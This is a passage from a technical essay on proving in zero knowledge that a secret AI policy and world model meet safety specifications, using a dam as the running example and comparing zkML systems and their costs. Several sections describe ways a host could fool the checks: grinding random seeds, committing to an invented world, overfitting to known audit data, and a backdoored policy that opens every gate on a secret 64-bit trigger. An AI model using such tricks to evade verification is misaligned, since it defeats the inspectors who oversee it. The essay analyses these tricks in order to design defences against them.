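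Both systems require the inspector's computer to take part while the proof runs. In zkUNSAT, a refutation with 3,000 steps and up to 300 claims per statement required exchanging about 210 megabytes. Two governments could handle this exchange, but a third country that wanted evidence would have to run the protocol itself.

### Lean inside a virtual machine

Lean can express nearly all of mathematics, including probability theory and calculus. Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University built zkPi, which shows that a Lean proof exists without revealing it. Their paper won the US National Security Agency's best-paper award, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*. They translated Lean's checker into equations by hand, and zkPi covers only part of the language. Wang, Li and colleagues note in *microLean and macroLean* (2026) that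 zkPi leaves out quotient types, which treat different descriptions of the same thing as equal. This matters for world models because Lean's main mathematical library uses a quotient type to define the real numbers.

Wang and colleagues, in a student project at MIT, avoided the hand translation by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, instruction by instruction. They took an existing Lean checker written in Rust, removed features such as printing and parallel processing, and ran it inside a zkVM called SP1. This approach covers all of Lean, but it is slow even for tiny theorems.

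| Theorem | Ordinary check | Proof that the check succeeded | The same in zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not not not A" implies "not A" | 1.2 ms | 12 s | 15 min |
| $n + 0 = 0 + n$ | 2.3 ms | 105 s | 19 min |
| $n + m = m + n$ | 2.6 ms | 120 s | 16 min |

Most of the time in the last column goes into a final step that turns the first proof into a zero-knowledge one of about 4 kilobytes. That step won't take longer for larger theorems, but the times in the third column will grow, and the last of them is already about 46,000 times the ordinary checking time. At that ratio, a proof that Lean checks in one minute would take a month. Luick and colleagues had found a similar slowdown when they ran an SMT checker in an older general-purpose system, where a six-step proof took nearly two hours, compared with two seconds in ZKSMT.

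The checker inside a zkVM also has to be free of bugs. Wang and colleagues recount how Google published a zero-knowledge proof in 2026 that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption. The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in the program Google had used to check the algorithm, and used them to produce a valid proof that it had an even faster algorithm, although it had no such algorithm.

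### When the theorem contains the secret

zkPi and Wang and colleagues' system hide the proof but publish the theorem. For the dam, the theorem is "this policy is safe in this world", so publishing it would reveal the world model. zkUNSAT and ZKSMT can hide the formula too, but then the inspector needs to know what the formula is about. Otherwise the host could refute "it is raining and it is not raining" and present the result as a proof about the dam.

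Luo and colleagues discuss the same problem for secret software. Their protocol can prove that a committed formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the program. They leave this second proof to future work and suggest that the host could build the formula from a public list of instruction models, secretly choosing one for each point in the program.

One possible repair for a world model is to commit to it as a list of axioms, though none of these papers does so. A proof would then be allowed to start only from statements in the committed list or in a public list. In the five-statement example, the committed list would contain statements 2 and 3, which describe the river. The inspector would write down statement 1, the policy, and statements 4 and 5, which describe the disaster to rule out. The extra work should be small, because ZKSMT already looks up entries in hidden tables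 at every step, and Luick and colleagues found that lookup time hardly depends on table size. If the invariant is also secret, the host must show that it used the same invariant for the starting state, the daily step and the specification.

A worse problem is that anything follows from contradictory axioms. A host who commits to both "the gates are open" and "the gates are not open" can prove any policy safe. This is the empty world again, and the contradiction can be hard to spot. For example, the axioms might conflict only when the level is above 78, so that dangerous states have no next state in the model. The remedy is again a proof that every state has a next state. Stating this directly requires quantifiers, but the host can avoid them by naming a particular next state. For the dam, it could name the level after a day without rain, $x' = x - u$, and refute the claim that this level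 ever breaks an axiom.

A cleaner solution in Lean is to enter the model as a definition, which can't make Lean's logic contradictory the way a false axiom can. Lean can also require the defined object to be of a certain type, such as "a transition system in which every state has a successor". The inspector would see the theorem "policy $\pi$ meets specification $\varphi$ in $W$" and know the meaning of everything in it except $W$. The checker would have to reject any axiom that the two sides had not agreed on. The scheme would also need a proper commitment to $W$. Wang and colleagues publish a hash of the checker's whole input but don't mention including a random number. Without one, a rival who guessed the input could confirm the guess.

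### A score that bounds the chance of disaster

If an extreme inflow can come about once in a century, the host can't honestly promise that the dam never overtops, but a supermartingale certificate can prove a bound such as "the probability of overtopping is at most 1%". The certificate gives every state $s$ a score $V(s)$ that meets three conditions:

- the score is never negative;
- it is at least 1 in every disaster;
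- from any state that is not yet a disaster, the average score after the next step is no higher than the current score.

The probability that a disaster ever happens is then at most the score of the starting state.

A gambler's winnings show why. Someone who starts with one penny and plays only fair or unfavourable games can't expect to have more than a penny on average at any later time. If the chance of reaching a pound were above 1%, the average would be above a penny. In symbols, let the run stop as soon as a disaster happens, and let $s_n$ be the state after $n$ steps. Since the score is at least 1 in a disaster and never negative elsewhere,

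$$\Pr(\text{disaster within } n \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[V(s_n)] \;\le\; V(s_0).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $n$, so the bound holds for runs of any length.

The host may not know the probabilities exactly. Suppose spring starts in a state with a score of 0.01. It leads either to a harmless summer with a score of 0, or to a dangerously full reservoir with a score of 0.05. One forecasting method gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.8 and 0.2. The average scores are

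$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01.$$

Neither is above 0.01, so the certificate passes under both forecasts. It also passes under any mixture of them, because a mixture's average score lies between the two. A third forecast of 0.7 and 0.3 would give 0.015 and fail.

Using a set of probabilities in this way is called imprecise probability. The bound holds even if a different member of the set applies each year. It can also be exact. For example, if a full reservoir floods with probability 0.05 and otherwise drains safely, the flood probability under the worst forecast is $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$, which equals the starting score.

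Ammann lists a closely related certificate, the reach-avoid supermartingale, among those that ARIA's toolkit should support. It shows that a system will probably reach a goal without a disaster on the way. The certificate's score must fall on average by some minimum amount until the system reaches the goal. Ammann also wants the toolkit to handle continuous states and imprecise probabilities.

### What the host would have to prove

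The general theorem about scores contains no secrets, so anyone can prove it in Lean in the open. The hidden proof then only has to show that one particular score meets the conditions in one particular model. For a finite model this is arithmetic. For every state $s$ and every listed forecast $k$, the host has to prove

$$\sum_{s'} P_k(s' \mid s)\, V(s') \le V(s),$$

where $P_k(s' \mid s)$ is the hidden probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the agreed policy. Each term is a product of two hidden numbers, and each inequality needs a range proof. The host also has to prove that the probabilities are not negative and add up to 1 for each state and forecast. If it could set them all to 0, every average would be 0 and any policy would pass.

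In the sepsis model from Gross's work, the natural score for a condition is the probability that a patient in it will die under the chosen treatment policy. The host can compute this score in private. With 717 states and a single forecast, the proof needs 717 inequalities. These require about 35,000 multiplications if the inspector may know which transitions are possible, and about 514,000 if not. By comparison, ZKSMT's three-hour run included 336 million multiplications of large numbers. Proving the inequalities therefore looks easily feasible for a model of this size, although the host would have to round the probabilities and allow a small margin for rounding error.

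Publishing the scores would avoid most of this work, because the proof would no longer have to multiply two hidden numbers. But a rival could then learn from the scores which states are closest to disaster.

### Continuous states

In a continuous model the host can't check one state at a time, and the average becomes an integral. Simple models still allow an exact proof. Let $x$ be the distance of the water level from its target, in units, with a flood at $x = 20$ and an empty reservoir, which also counts as a disaster, at $x = -20$. Each day the policy shrinks the distance by a factor $a$ and the weather adds a random amount $w$:

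$$x' = a x + w.$$

Suppose $w$ averages 0 whatever the level, and has variance $\sigma^2$. A natural score is $V(x) = x^2/400$, which reaches 1 at both disasters. But this score is 0 when the level is exactly on target, and any weather at all raises it. The condition therefore has to allow a small average increase $c$ each day, and the bound over $T$ days becomes $V(x_0) + cT$. The host has to prove that

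$$V(x) + c - \mathbb{E}[V(x')] \;=\; \frac{(1 - a^2)\,x^2}{400} + \left(c - \frac{\sigma^2}{400}\right) \;\ge\; 0$$

for every $x$. Since $x^2$ is never negative, it is enough that $a^2 \le 1$ and $\sigma^2 \le 400c$. A claim about infinitely many water levels has become two range proofs about hidden numbers. With $a = 0.5$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c = 0.0025$, a reservoir that starts 2 units off target has a probability of disaster of at most $0.01 + 7 \times 0.0025 = 2.75\%$ over a week. The same bound covers every weather distribution with mean 0 and variance at most 1, so the host doesn't have to commit to a particular one.

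With several interacting reservoirs, $a$ becomes a matrix, and the host has to prove a matrix inequality like the one in the Joint Lyapunov proposal for groups of AI agents. For polynomial models, the host can try to write the whole expression as a sum of squares. Semidefinite programming can often find such a sum.

Neither method suits a model or policy that contains a large neural network. For such systems, researchers train a second neural network to produce the score. To check it, they can divide the states into small cells and test the centre of each one. Let $D(s) = V(s) - \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ be the average drop in the score from state $s$. If $D$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and no point of a cell is further than $h$ from its centre $m$, then

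$$D(m) \ge K h$$

guarantees that the score doesn't rise on average from anywhere in the cell. To do this in zero knowledge, the host would have to prove the value of $K$ for hidden networks and put an upper limit on each average. It could do the latter by sorting the possible weather into bins and taking the worst score in each bin. It would then have to repeat the test for every cell. Six water levels with 100 divisions each make $10^{12}$ cells, the same number that defeated the first scheme of Berrang and colleagues, and each cell needs several runs of a neural network inside the proof.

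## Proofs about neural networks and what they cost

Researchers already know how to prove that a neural network produced a given output. Their field, zkML (zero-knowledge proofs about machine-learning computations), grew out of a commercial problem. A customer who pays for answers from a large AI model can't tell whether the provider secretly used a cheaper one. With a zkML proof, the provider can show that an answer came from a model it has committed to, without revealing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

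A host could use the same tools if its policy is a neural network. The world model may also be a neural network. Engineers could train it on decades of records to predict tomorrow's water level from today's, instead of writing rules about the river.

### Turning a network into equations

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Running the network once from input to output is called a forward pass. Computers normally do this with floating-point numbers, rounding after every step. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that the result can then depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers, so the same input can give different outputs. zkML systems therefore round the weights and all intermediate values to whole numbers, and prove statements about this rounded network in a finite field.

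Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum of products. A protocol called sumcheck lets the inspector verify such a sum without adding it up. Take the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and the inputs 1, 0, 2, 1. The host claims that the products add up to 1 + 0 + 6 + 4 = 11. Label the four positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The formulas

$$w(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(x,y) = 1 + x - y$$

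give the right weight and input at each position, but they also have values everywhere else, and the protocol makes use of these.

1. The host adds up the products over $y$ only and sends the resulting polynomial, $g(x) = 1 + 5x + 4x^2$. The inspector checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 10 = 11$.
2. The inspector picks a random $x$, say 3. Since $g(3) = 52$, the host must now show that $w(3,y)\,v(3,y)$ adds up to 52 over $y = 0$ and $y = 1$.
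3. The host sends $h(y) = (7+y)(4-y)$. The inspector checks that $h(0) + h(1) = 28 + 24 = 52$.
4. The inspector picks a random $y$, say 5, and computes $h(5) = -12$. The host then uses its commitments to prove that $w(3,5) = 12$ and $v(3,5) = -1$, whose product is indeed −12.

A host who claimed 12 instead of 11 would have to send a wrong polynomial in the first round. At a random $x$, the error almost certainly carries into the next round, and the final check against the commitments reveals it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. The polynomials contain information about the weights, and the host has to mask that information for the proof to be zero-knowledge.

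*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes how most recent systems chain such checks together, starting with the network's output and working backwards. Checking one layer leaves a claim to check about that layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. The chain ends at the network's input, which the inspector either knows or has a commitment to.

The nonlinear functions don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications, so the systems use tables. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, lists 65,536 input values of a common function called GELU with their outputs. Using this table instead of the exact function causes an average error of 0.026%. The host then has to prove that every pair of values it used appears in the table. One method compares two sums of fractions. If the computation uses entry 3 twice and entry 7 once, then

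$$\frac{1}{X-3} + \frac{1}{X-3} + \frac{1}{X-7} = \frac{2}{X-3} + \frac{1}{X-7}.$$

The left side comes from the computation, and the right side comes from the table and the host's count of how often it used each entry. If the host used a value that is not in the table, such as 9, the left side would contain a term $1/(X-9)$ that no term on the right can match. The inspector tests the equation at a random $X$.

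Finite fields create another loophole, because in a field with $p$ elements, $p$ copies of the same false term add up to zero. This is a practical risk for Solberg's system, Sable, which uses a prime of only about 2 billion for speed, while one long input can require 700 billion lookups. Sable therefore splits the lookups into batches smaller than the prime and checks each batch separately.

The rounded network differs slightly from the original. Solberg tested a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and found that the rounded and original versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, with another system, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the rounded model's first choice at every position. This is a serious problem for a company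 that sells access to an existing model, because an honest provider may then be unable to produce a proof, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. A host can avoid this problem by using the rounded policy to control the dam.

### What a proof costs in 2026

Most zkML benchmarks use language models. A policy that controls a dam could use a much smaller network, but a policy that handles many kinds of tasks would probably be at least as large as these models.

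In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. It ran on a single A100, a GPU of the kind AI companies use to run their models. The table compares it with later systems. The figures for zkLLM, zkGPT, DeepProve and Attestable come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026). Those for Anthropic's FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

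| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | one A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | server without GPU | about 1.5 |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | server without GPU | 2.9 |
| Attestable (2026, company figure) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | one H100 GPU | 53 |
| Sable (2026, company figure, not zero-knowledge) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 |
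| FlashProve (2026, company figure) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | one H100 GPU | 110 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the hardware, input lengths and security levels differ. FlashProve's model also needs less computation than its size suggests, since it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters per token. Newer systems are still faster. Solberg calculates that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the model that FlashProve uses. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take nine seconds, although it reaches that rate by proving 24 inputs together.

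Anthropic and Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, have released their code. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable had published nothing by August 2026 that would let outsiders rerun its benchmarks, and it labels its results "alpha".

Proving still takes much longer than running the model. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as standard software does to process the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own engine takes to compute the same tokens. Solberg puts the price of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. The ratio is much higher for older systems. Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a response that the model computed in under a tenth of a second.

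Xia and colleagues give several reasons for this gap. AI chips are built for low-precision multiplication, and most proof systems can't use the chips' fastest parts. Proofs also involve many kinds of work, and the kind that takes longest depends on the system and the input length. In zkLLM, the slowest step was proving values of committed data at 1,024 tokens, and recomputing the network in the finite field at 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM, but the total time for one layer only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some changes cancelled out the gains from others.

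A host has to commit to the weights only once. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to its model, and the commitment can then be used for about 16 million requests. This suits a host who wants to prove many things about the same policy.

### Memory

A proof has to cover every intermediate value of a computation as well as its result. For an input of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers. At four bytes each, they fill 2.4 terabytes, or 30 times the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU.

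Lack of memory can therefore stop a proof. Xia and colleagues found that the proof of one training step for a 13-billion-parameter model didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. DeepProve needed 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory for 1,024 tokens on a model with only 270 million parameters. Adding processors doesn't necessarily help either. Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkGPT on a 192-core machine, and it stopped getting faster beyond 16 parallel threads because the threads were waiting for data from memory.

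The usual remedy is to divide the network into blocks of layers and prove one block at a time. The host commits to the values passed between blocks, and the proofs on both sides of each boundary use the same commitment, so the host can't change the values in between. With this method, Sanjaya and colleagues reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1. When they proved the blocks in parallel instead, the proof for GPT-2 finished up to 4.83 times faster, and up to 6.84 times faster when they also divided the input text. Sable also works layer by layer, and recomputes many values instead of storing them. FlashProve's prover runs on one 80-gigabyte GPU, but still needs about 290 gigabytes of the computer's main memory.

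### A correct run is not a safe policy

All these systems prove that a network computed a particular output correctly from a particular input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) calls this property computational integrity. A safety specification instead requires that no possible course of events lead to a disaster. If the host proves that its policy orders a release of 20 at a water level of 81, the inspector still doesn't know what the policy does at 82, or whether a release of 20 is enough.

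The claim about all courses of events is much harder to prove. The system by Zhong and colleagues covers every input within a small distance of a given one and handles networks with 2.9 million parameters. FlashProve handles a model more than 100,000 times larger, but each of its proofs covers a single input.

Proving that a network ran correctly also reveals little about its quality. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the architecture and size of a large model but chooses weights that make it compute no more than a much smaller one, and the proofs still verify. A host could likewise commit to an enormous world model whose weights make it always predict calm weather, and every forward pass would still be computed correctly.

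This limits what the new systems can contribute to an agreement between states. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of this kind could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. They suit that purpose when verifiers need to establish which model produced an output, or how a committed model answers an auditor's test questions, as in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). But a state is a more capable opponent than a company that wants to save on computing. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

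### Safety by proved simulation

Many correct runs can still support a statistical claim. The host could simulate the policy in the world model many times, with random weather, and prove that none of the runs ended in a disaster. No published system does this, but most of the parts exist.

A random seed determines the starting level and all the chance events of a run. The policy network then chooses a release, the world-model network predicts the next level, and these two steps repeat until the run ends. The host proves every forward pass and that the level never exceeded 100. Unlike an AI company's customer, who sees the question and the answer, the inspector must not see the levels in between, because a rise from 79 to 85 in one day would reveal the inflow. The host therefore has to commit to each level and use the same commitment as the output of one pass and the input of the next. Sanjaya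 and colleagues already link blocks of layers in this way, and Wang's system lets the input stay hidden.

Let $q$ be the probability that a run ends in disaster. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no disaster in $N$ runs is

$$(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}.$$

For $q = 1/10{,}000$ and $N = 30{,}000$, this is $e^{-3}$, or just under 5%. A policy that fails more often than once in 10,000 runs would complete all 30,000 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time, so passing the test excludes such a failure rate at 95% confidence. As with every other kind of certificate, this applies only to the committed world model.

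If a run covers 50 days and needs one pass of each network per day, it takes 100 passes, and the whole test takes 3 million. At zkLLM's 803 seconds per pass, the proofs would take 2.4 billion seconds, or 76 years, on one GPU and 28 days on 1,000 GPUs. The next table repeats the calculation with two systems from 2026.

| System | Input per pass | Time per pass | All proofs on one GPU | On 1,000 GPUs |
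|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 76 years | 28 days |
| Sable | 2,048 tokens | about 46 s | 4.4 years | 39 hours |
| FlashProve | 1,024 tokens | about 9 s | 0.9 years | 8 hours |

The time for Sable is half its time for 4,096 tokens. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so its row applies only if a description of the river fits into half the space. Even with twice as many tokens, the proofs would take less than a day on 1,000 GPUs.

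Neither system would work for this test as it stands. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal secret weights, while the test needs 3 million. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg notes that it doesn't check random sampling, so the host would have to supply the random numbers as part of the world model's input. By default, FlashProve also checks only one token per request. A water level may fit into one token, but the state of a power grid would not, so the host would have to use the option that checks every token. Ticong reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to the speed.

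The inspector also needs storage and computing time. A FlashProve proof takes up about 19 megabytes, so 3 million of them fill 56 terabytes. Checking one takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread. A computer that checks 24 at a time would need about a month to check them all, assuming that the checks don't slow each other down.

Proving only a random sample of the passes would take far less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to all the intermediate values of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the inspector checks a few of them in about 12 milliseconds. Song's system also relies on random samples. Spot checks are good at finding large-scale cheating, but a host in this test has to hide only a few runs. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs produces about three disasters in 30,000. If the inspector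 asked for proofs of 300 random runs, it would miss all three about 97% of the time. It would learn nothing from the other 29,700 runs, so it could exclude only failure rates above 1%.

An honest host could also fail the test by chance. If its policy causes a disaster once in 100,000 runs, a tenth of the limit, it still has a 26% chance of at least one disaster in 30,000 runs. The two states could agree to allow one disaster and raise the number of runs to 47,500. A policy at the limit would still pass less than 5% of the time, but the honest host's chance of passing would rise from 74% to 92%.

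### Who chooses the random seeds

If the host chose the seeds, it could run the simulations privately and keep only the seeds whose runs end well. A policy that floods the valley in half of all runs would pass after about 60,000 private simulations. If the inspector chose the seeds, and the seeds set the weather directly, the inspector could choose the heaviest rain every day. A policy that is safe in realistic weather might then fail, and the inspector would learn something about the secret model from each result.

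The states can instead choose the seeds together:

1. The host commits to its world model and policy.
2. The host picks a random number $a$ and commits to it.
3. The inspector announces a random number $b$.
4. The host reveals $a$, and both sides feed $a + b$ into a hash function that produces the seeds for all runs.

If at least one side picks its number at random, the sum is random (the addition wraps around, as on a clock). The host has to commit to the world model first, since otherwise it could adjust the model to suit the seeds. If the host breaks off after step 3, the inspector must count that as a failure, because by then the host can work out how the runs will end.

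In many proof systems, the host produces the random challenge itself by hashing its own commitments, as in the folding step of Berrang and colleagues' scheme. This is safe in those systems because each attempt to cheat has a negligible chance of success. But in the simulation test, a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing. If the host got the seeds by hashing its own commitment, it could keep committing to the same model with a new random number, getting new seeds each time, until the policy passed. This would take about 20 attempts on average. The host could run the simulations without proofs and abandon each attempt at the first disaster, so it would need some 190,000 simulations in total. If a proof takes 80 times as long as a simulation, these simulations would take less than a tenth as long as the proofs for the test.

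Cryptographers call this grinding. Song's system allows for up to $2^{64}$ attempts when the provider generates its own challenges, and then needs 315 random samples. With an outside seed, it needs only 153, though for a less strict error limit. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves randomly chosen layers of models with up to 70 billion parameters, includes experiments on grinding and on using a beacon, a public source of random numbers. To protect the simulation test against $2^{64}$ attempts with an error of at most $2^{-40}$, the host would have to prove about 720,000 runs instead of 30,000. Having the inspector supply a random number takes much less work.

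### Rare disasters

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 allows one disaster every 50 days if 10,000 copies of the policy are running at once. Ruling out a failure rate of $q$ with 95% confidence takes about $3/q$ runs, or 3 million runs for a rate of 1 in a million. At FlashProve's speed, that would take about 90 years on one GPU, or a month on 1,000. For a rate of 1 in a billion, even 1,000 GPUs would need about 90 years.

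Engineers often estimate rare risks by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting the result. For example, the host could simulate extreme storms far more often than they occur. If this makes every sequence of events that ends in a flood at least 100 times more likely, 30,000 runs without a flood exclude a true rate of 1 in a million. But someone has to show that the factor of 100 holds for every such sequence. If ordinary rain and a broken sensor can also cause a flood, simulating more storms doesn't make that sequence more likely, and may make it less likely. The inspector can't check for such sequences in a model it can't see.

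Simulation also doesn't protect against a trap. A rival state could train a policy to open all the gates when it receives a particular message. If the message is a random 64-bit code, a random simulation would include it about once in $2^{64}$ attempts, so the policy would pass any feasible test. A supermartingale certificate would catch the trap because it has to hold in every state, provided that the world model includes the possibility that someone sends the code.

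## Showing that the hidden model and the certified policy are the real ones

The host decides everything in the world model, including whether it contains such a message. Every proof described so far covers only the committed model, so a host could pass by inventing a world in which its policy is harmless. For the dam, it could commit to a river that never brings more than 6 units a day, even though its own hydrologists expect 25 in a bad spring. The certificate "85 or lower" would be valid for the invented river, but the real reservoir could still overtop.

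Warhead inspectors face a similar problem and can partly solve it by taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile. An inspector of world models would need other evidence, such as records of the real river, forecasts that come true, the host's conduct, or a second model that the inspector built.

### Whether any model is accurate enough

Some critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that even an honest host could supply a good enough model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs hold for systems of symbols, while safety depends on what happens in the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but nobody proved anything about the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for about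 20% of the risk on Mars missions, so a perfect proof about the software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

Threats from advanced AI can be harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter on the essay objects that nobody needs to simulate a body to check a narrower claim, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens.

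Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the original paper, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Nobody can predict tomorrow's inflow to the unit exactly, but "at most 30 units" may still be true every day. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the policy to be safe for all of them. They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, good enough models should be too.

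A wider model is more likely to be true but harder to certify. The dam's policy is safe for inflows of up to 20 units, so it can't be certified under a model that allows 30. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that models both sound and narrow enough to be useful are feasible, and thinks the approach suits only well-understood, closed domains. A river is fairly close to such a domain, but the reactions of foreign governments are not. The argument about dangerous AI systems doesn't help the inspector much either, because it suggests that good models can exist but not that the host has committed to one.

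The defenders' other reply is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a more cautious policy if observations depart from the model's predictions. At the dam, an inflow of 7 would trigger the switch. This works if the model's errors show up gradually, as inflows of 7, then 9, then 12, but not if the first departure is a storm of 25, because the dam would flood on the day the alarm went off. A stricter design allows the advanced policy to enter only states from which a simple backup policy can still restore safety. The dam could survive a storm of 25 from any level up to 75, for instance, so 75 would be the limit. But setting that limit requires knowing that a storm of 25 is possible, so the backup depends on a model too.

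A host might also ignore an inconvenient alarm. The inspector could therefore ask the host to prove each day that the committed model allowed what both sides saw happen, and treat a missing proof as an alarm.

### Scoring the hidden model on the inspector's data

The inspector can ask for the same proof about the past. If it has a record of many days, each with a starting level, a release and the next morning's level, the host can prove that its committed model allows each recorded step. In Berrang and colleagues' first scheme, the host would show that its polynomial equals 1 at the recorded steps, just as it shows that the polynomial equals 0 at the forbidden ones. In the second, it would show that each recorded step satisfies one of the secret rules. Berrang and colleagues built neither test, and the host would have to commit to the river model without merging the policy into it, but known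 tools should be enough to do this.

This test rules out the empty world, which has no steps and so allows none of the recorded days. A model that allows everything would pass, but no useful policy is safe in it. As long as the safety proof and the data test refer to the same commitment, the host can't pass the data test with a cautious model and prove safety in a more optimistic one.

If the world model is a neural network, the host has to prove a score. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) describes a procedure for language models:

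1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test inputs.
4. The developer computes the score and proves in zero knowledge that the committed model achieves it on those inputs.

The usual score is the loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. For a model of a river, $p$ would be the probability it gave to the next day's true level. Other scoring rules can measure fairness between groups or how a model responds to harmful requests.

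For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and inputs of 512 tokens, the commitment takes 138 to 206 seconds and a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU. At 13 billion parameters, a proof takes 131 seconds. The auditor can check it in less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate measurements of each operation on artificial data, not timings of a complete proof. Proving how a model was trained takes much longer. An earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove each training step of a network with 10 million parameters.

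*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier way to prove test scores. The method bundles one proof per test input with a hash of the model's weights, so that anyone can confirm that a single hidden model produced all the answers. A proof took 0.3 seconds for a network with 3,600 parameters. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, it took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key file. The simplest bundle shows every output of the model, which would give away a secret world model one prediction at a time. A host would therefore need the version with an additional proof that reveals only the final score, which the paper also describes.

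A proof of correct inference does not by itself show that the committed weights are meaningful, so these tests depend on known right answers and on an honest choice of questions. The order of the steps matters too. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a provider who knows the test data before committing can score over 99% in the audit and less than 30% on fresh data. The remedy is to commit first and sample afterwards, as in zkLLMPoT. The paper proves that with $n$ fresh, independent samples, the measured error rate misses the true one by more than $\delta$ with probability at most

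$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

For 10,000 samples and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is below 0.1%. An auditor who wants to pass every model with a true error rate of up to 1% would accept a measured rate of up to 3%, and could be confident that the true rate is at most 5%. For a dam, a 5% error rate is about 18 days a year. With 40,000 samples, the margin halves to 1 percentage point.

Fresh data about a river is hard to find. The host has records of past years, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* warns against reusing test data once the provider has seen much of it. The inspector would do best to use measurements that the host lacks, perhaps from the inspector's own gauges downstream. If the host supplied the data, it could invent the records as easily as the model. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which certifies hidden models relative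 to a committed training set, therefore excludes forged data from its threat model and relies on an outside source to authenticate the data.

### What random checks miss

Suppose the committed model is wrong on 0.1% of days, meaning that it excludes what really happens on those days. The probability that it passes 1,000 checks on randomly chosen days is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

The table gives the same calculation for other error rates. Its last two columns show how many checks the inspector needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and how many years of daily records those checks require.

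| Days on which the model is wrong | Chance of passing 1,000 checks | Checks needed | Years of daily records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 82 |
| 1 day in a century | 97% | 109,000 | 300 |

The obstacle is a lack of data, not computing power. Few rivers have 300 years of daily records, whereas 109,000 proofs at 131 seconds each would take 165 days on one GPU, or about four hours on 1,000. If a storm of 25 units has a 1% chance of occurring each year, there is a 74% chance that 30 years of complete records contain no such storm, so an honest host could easily miss it too.

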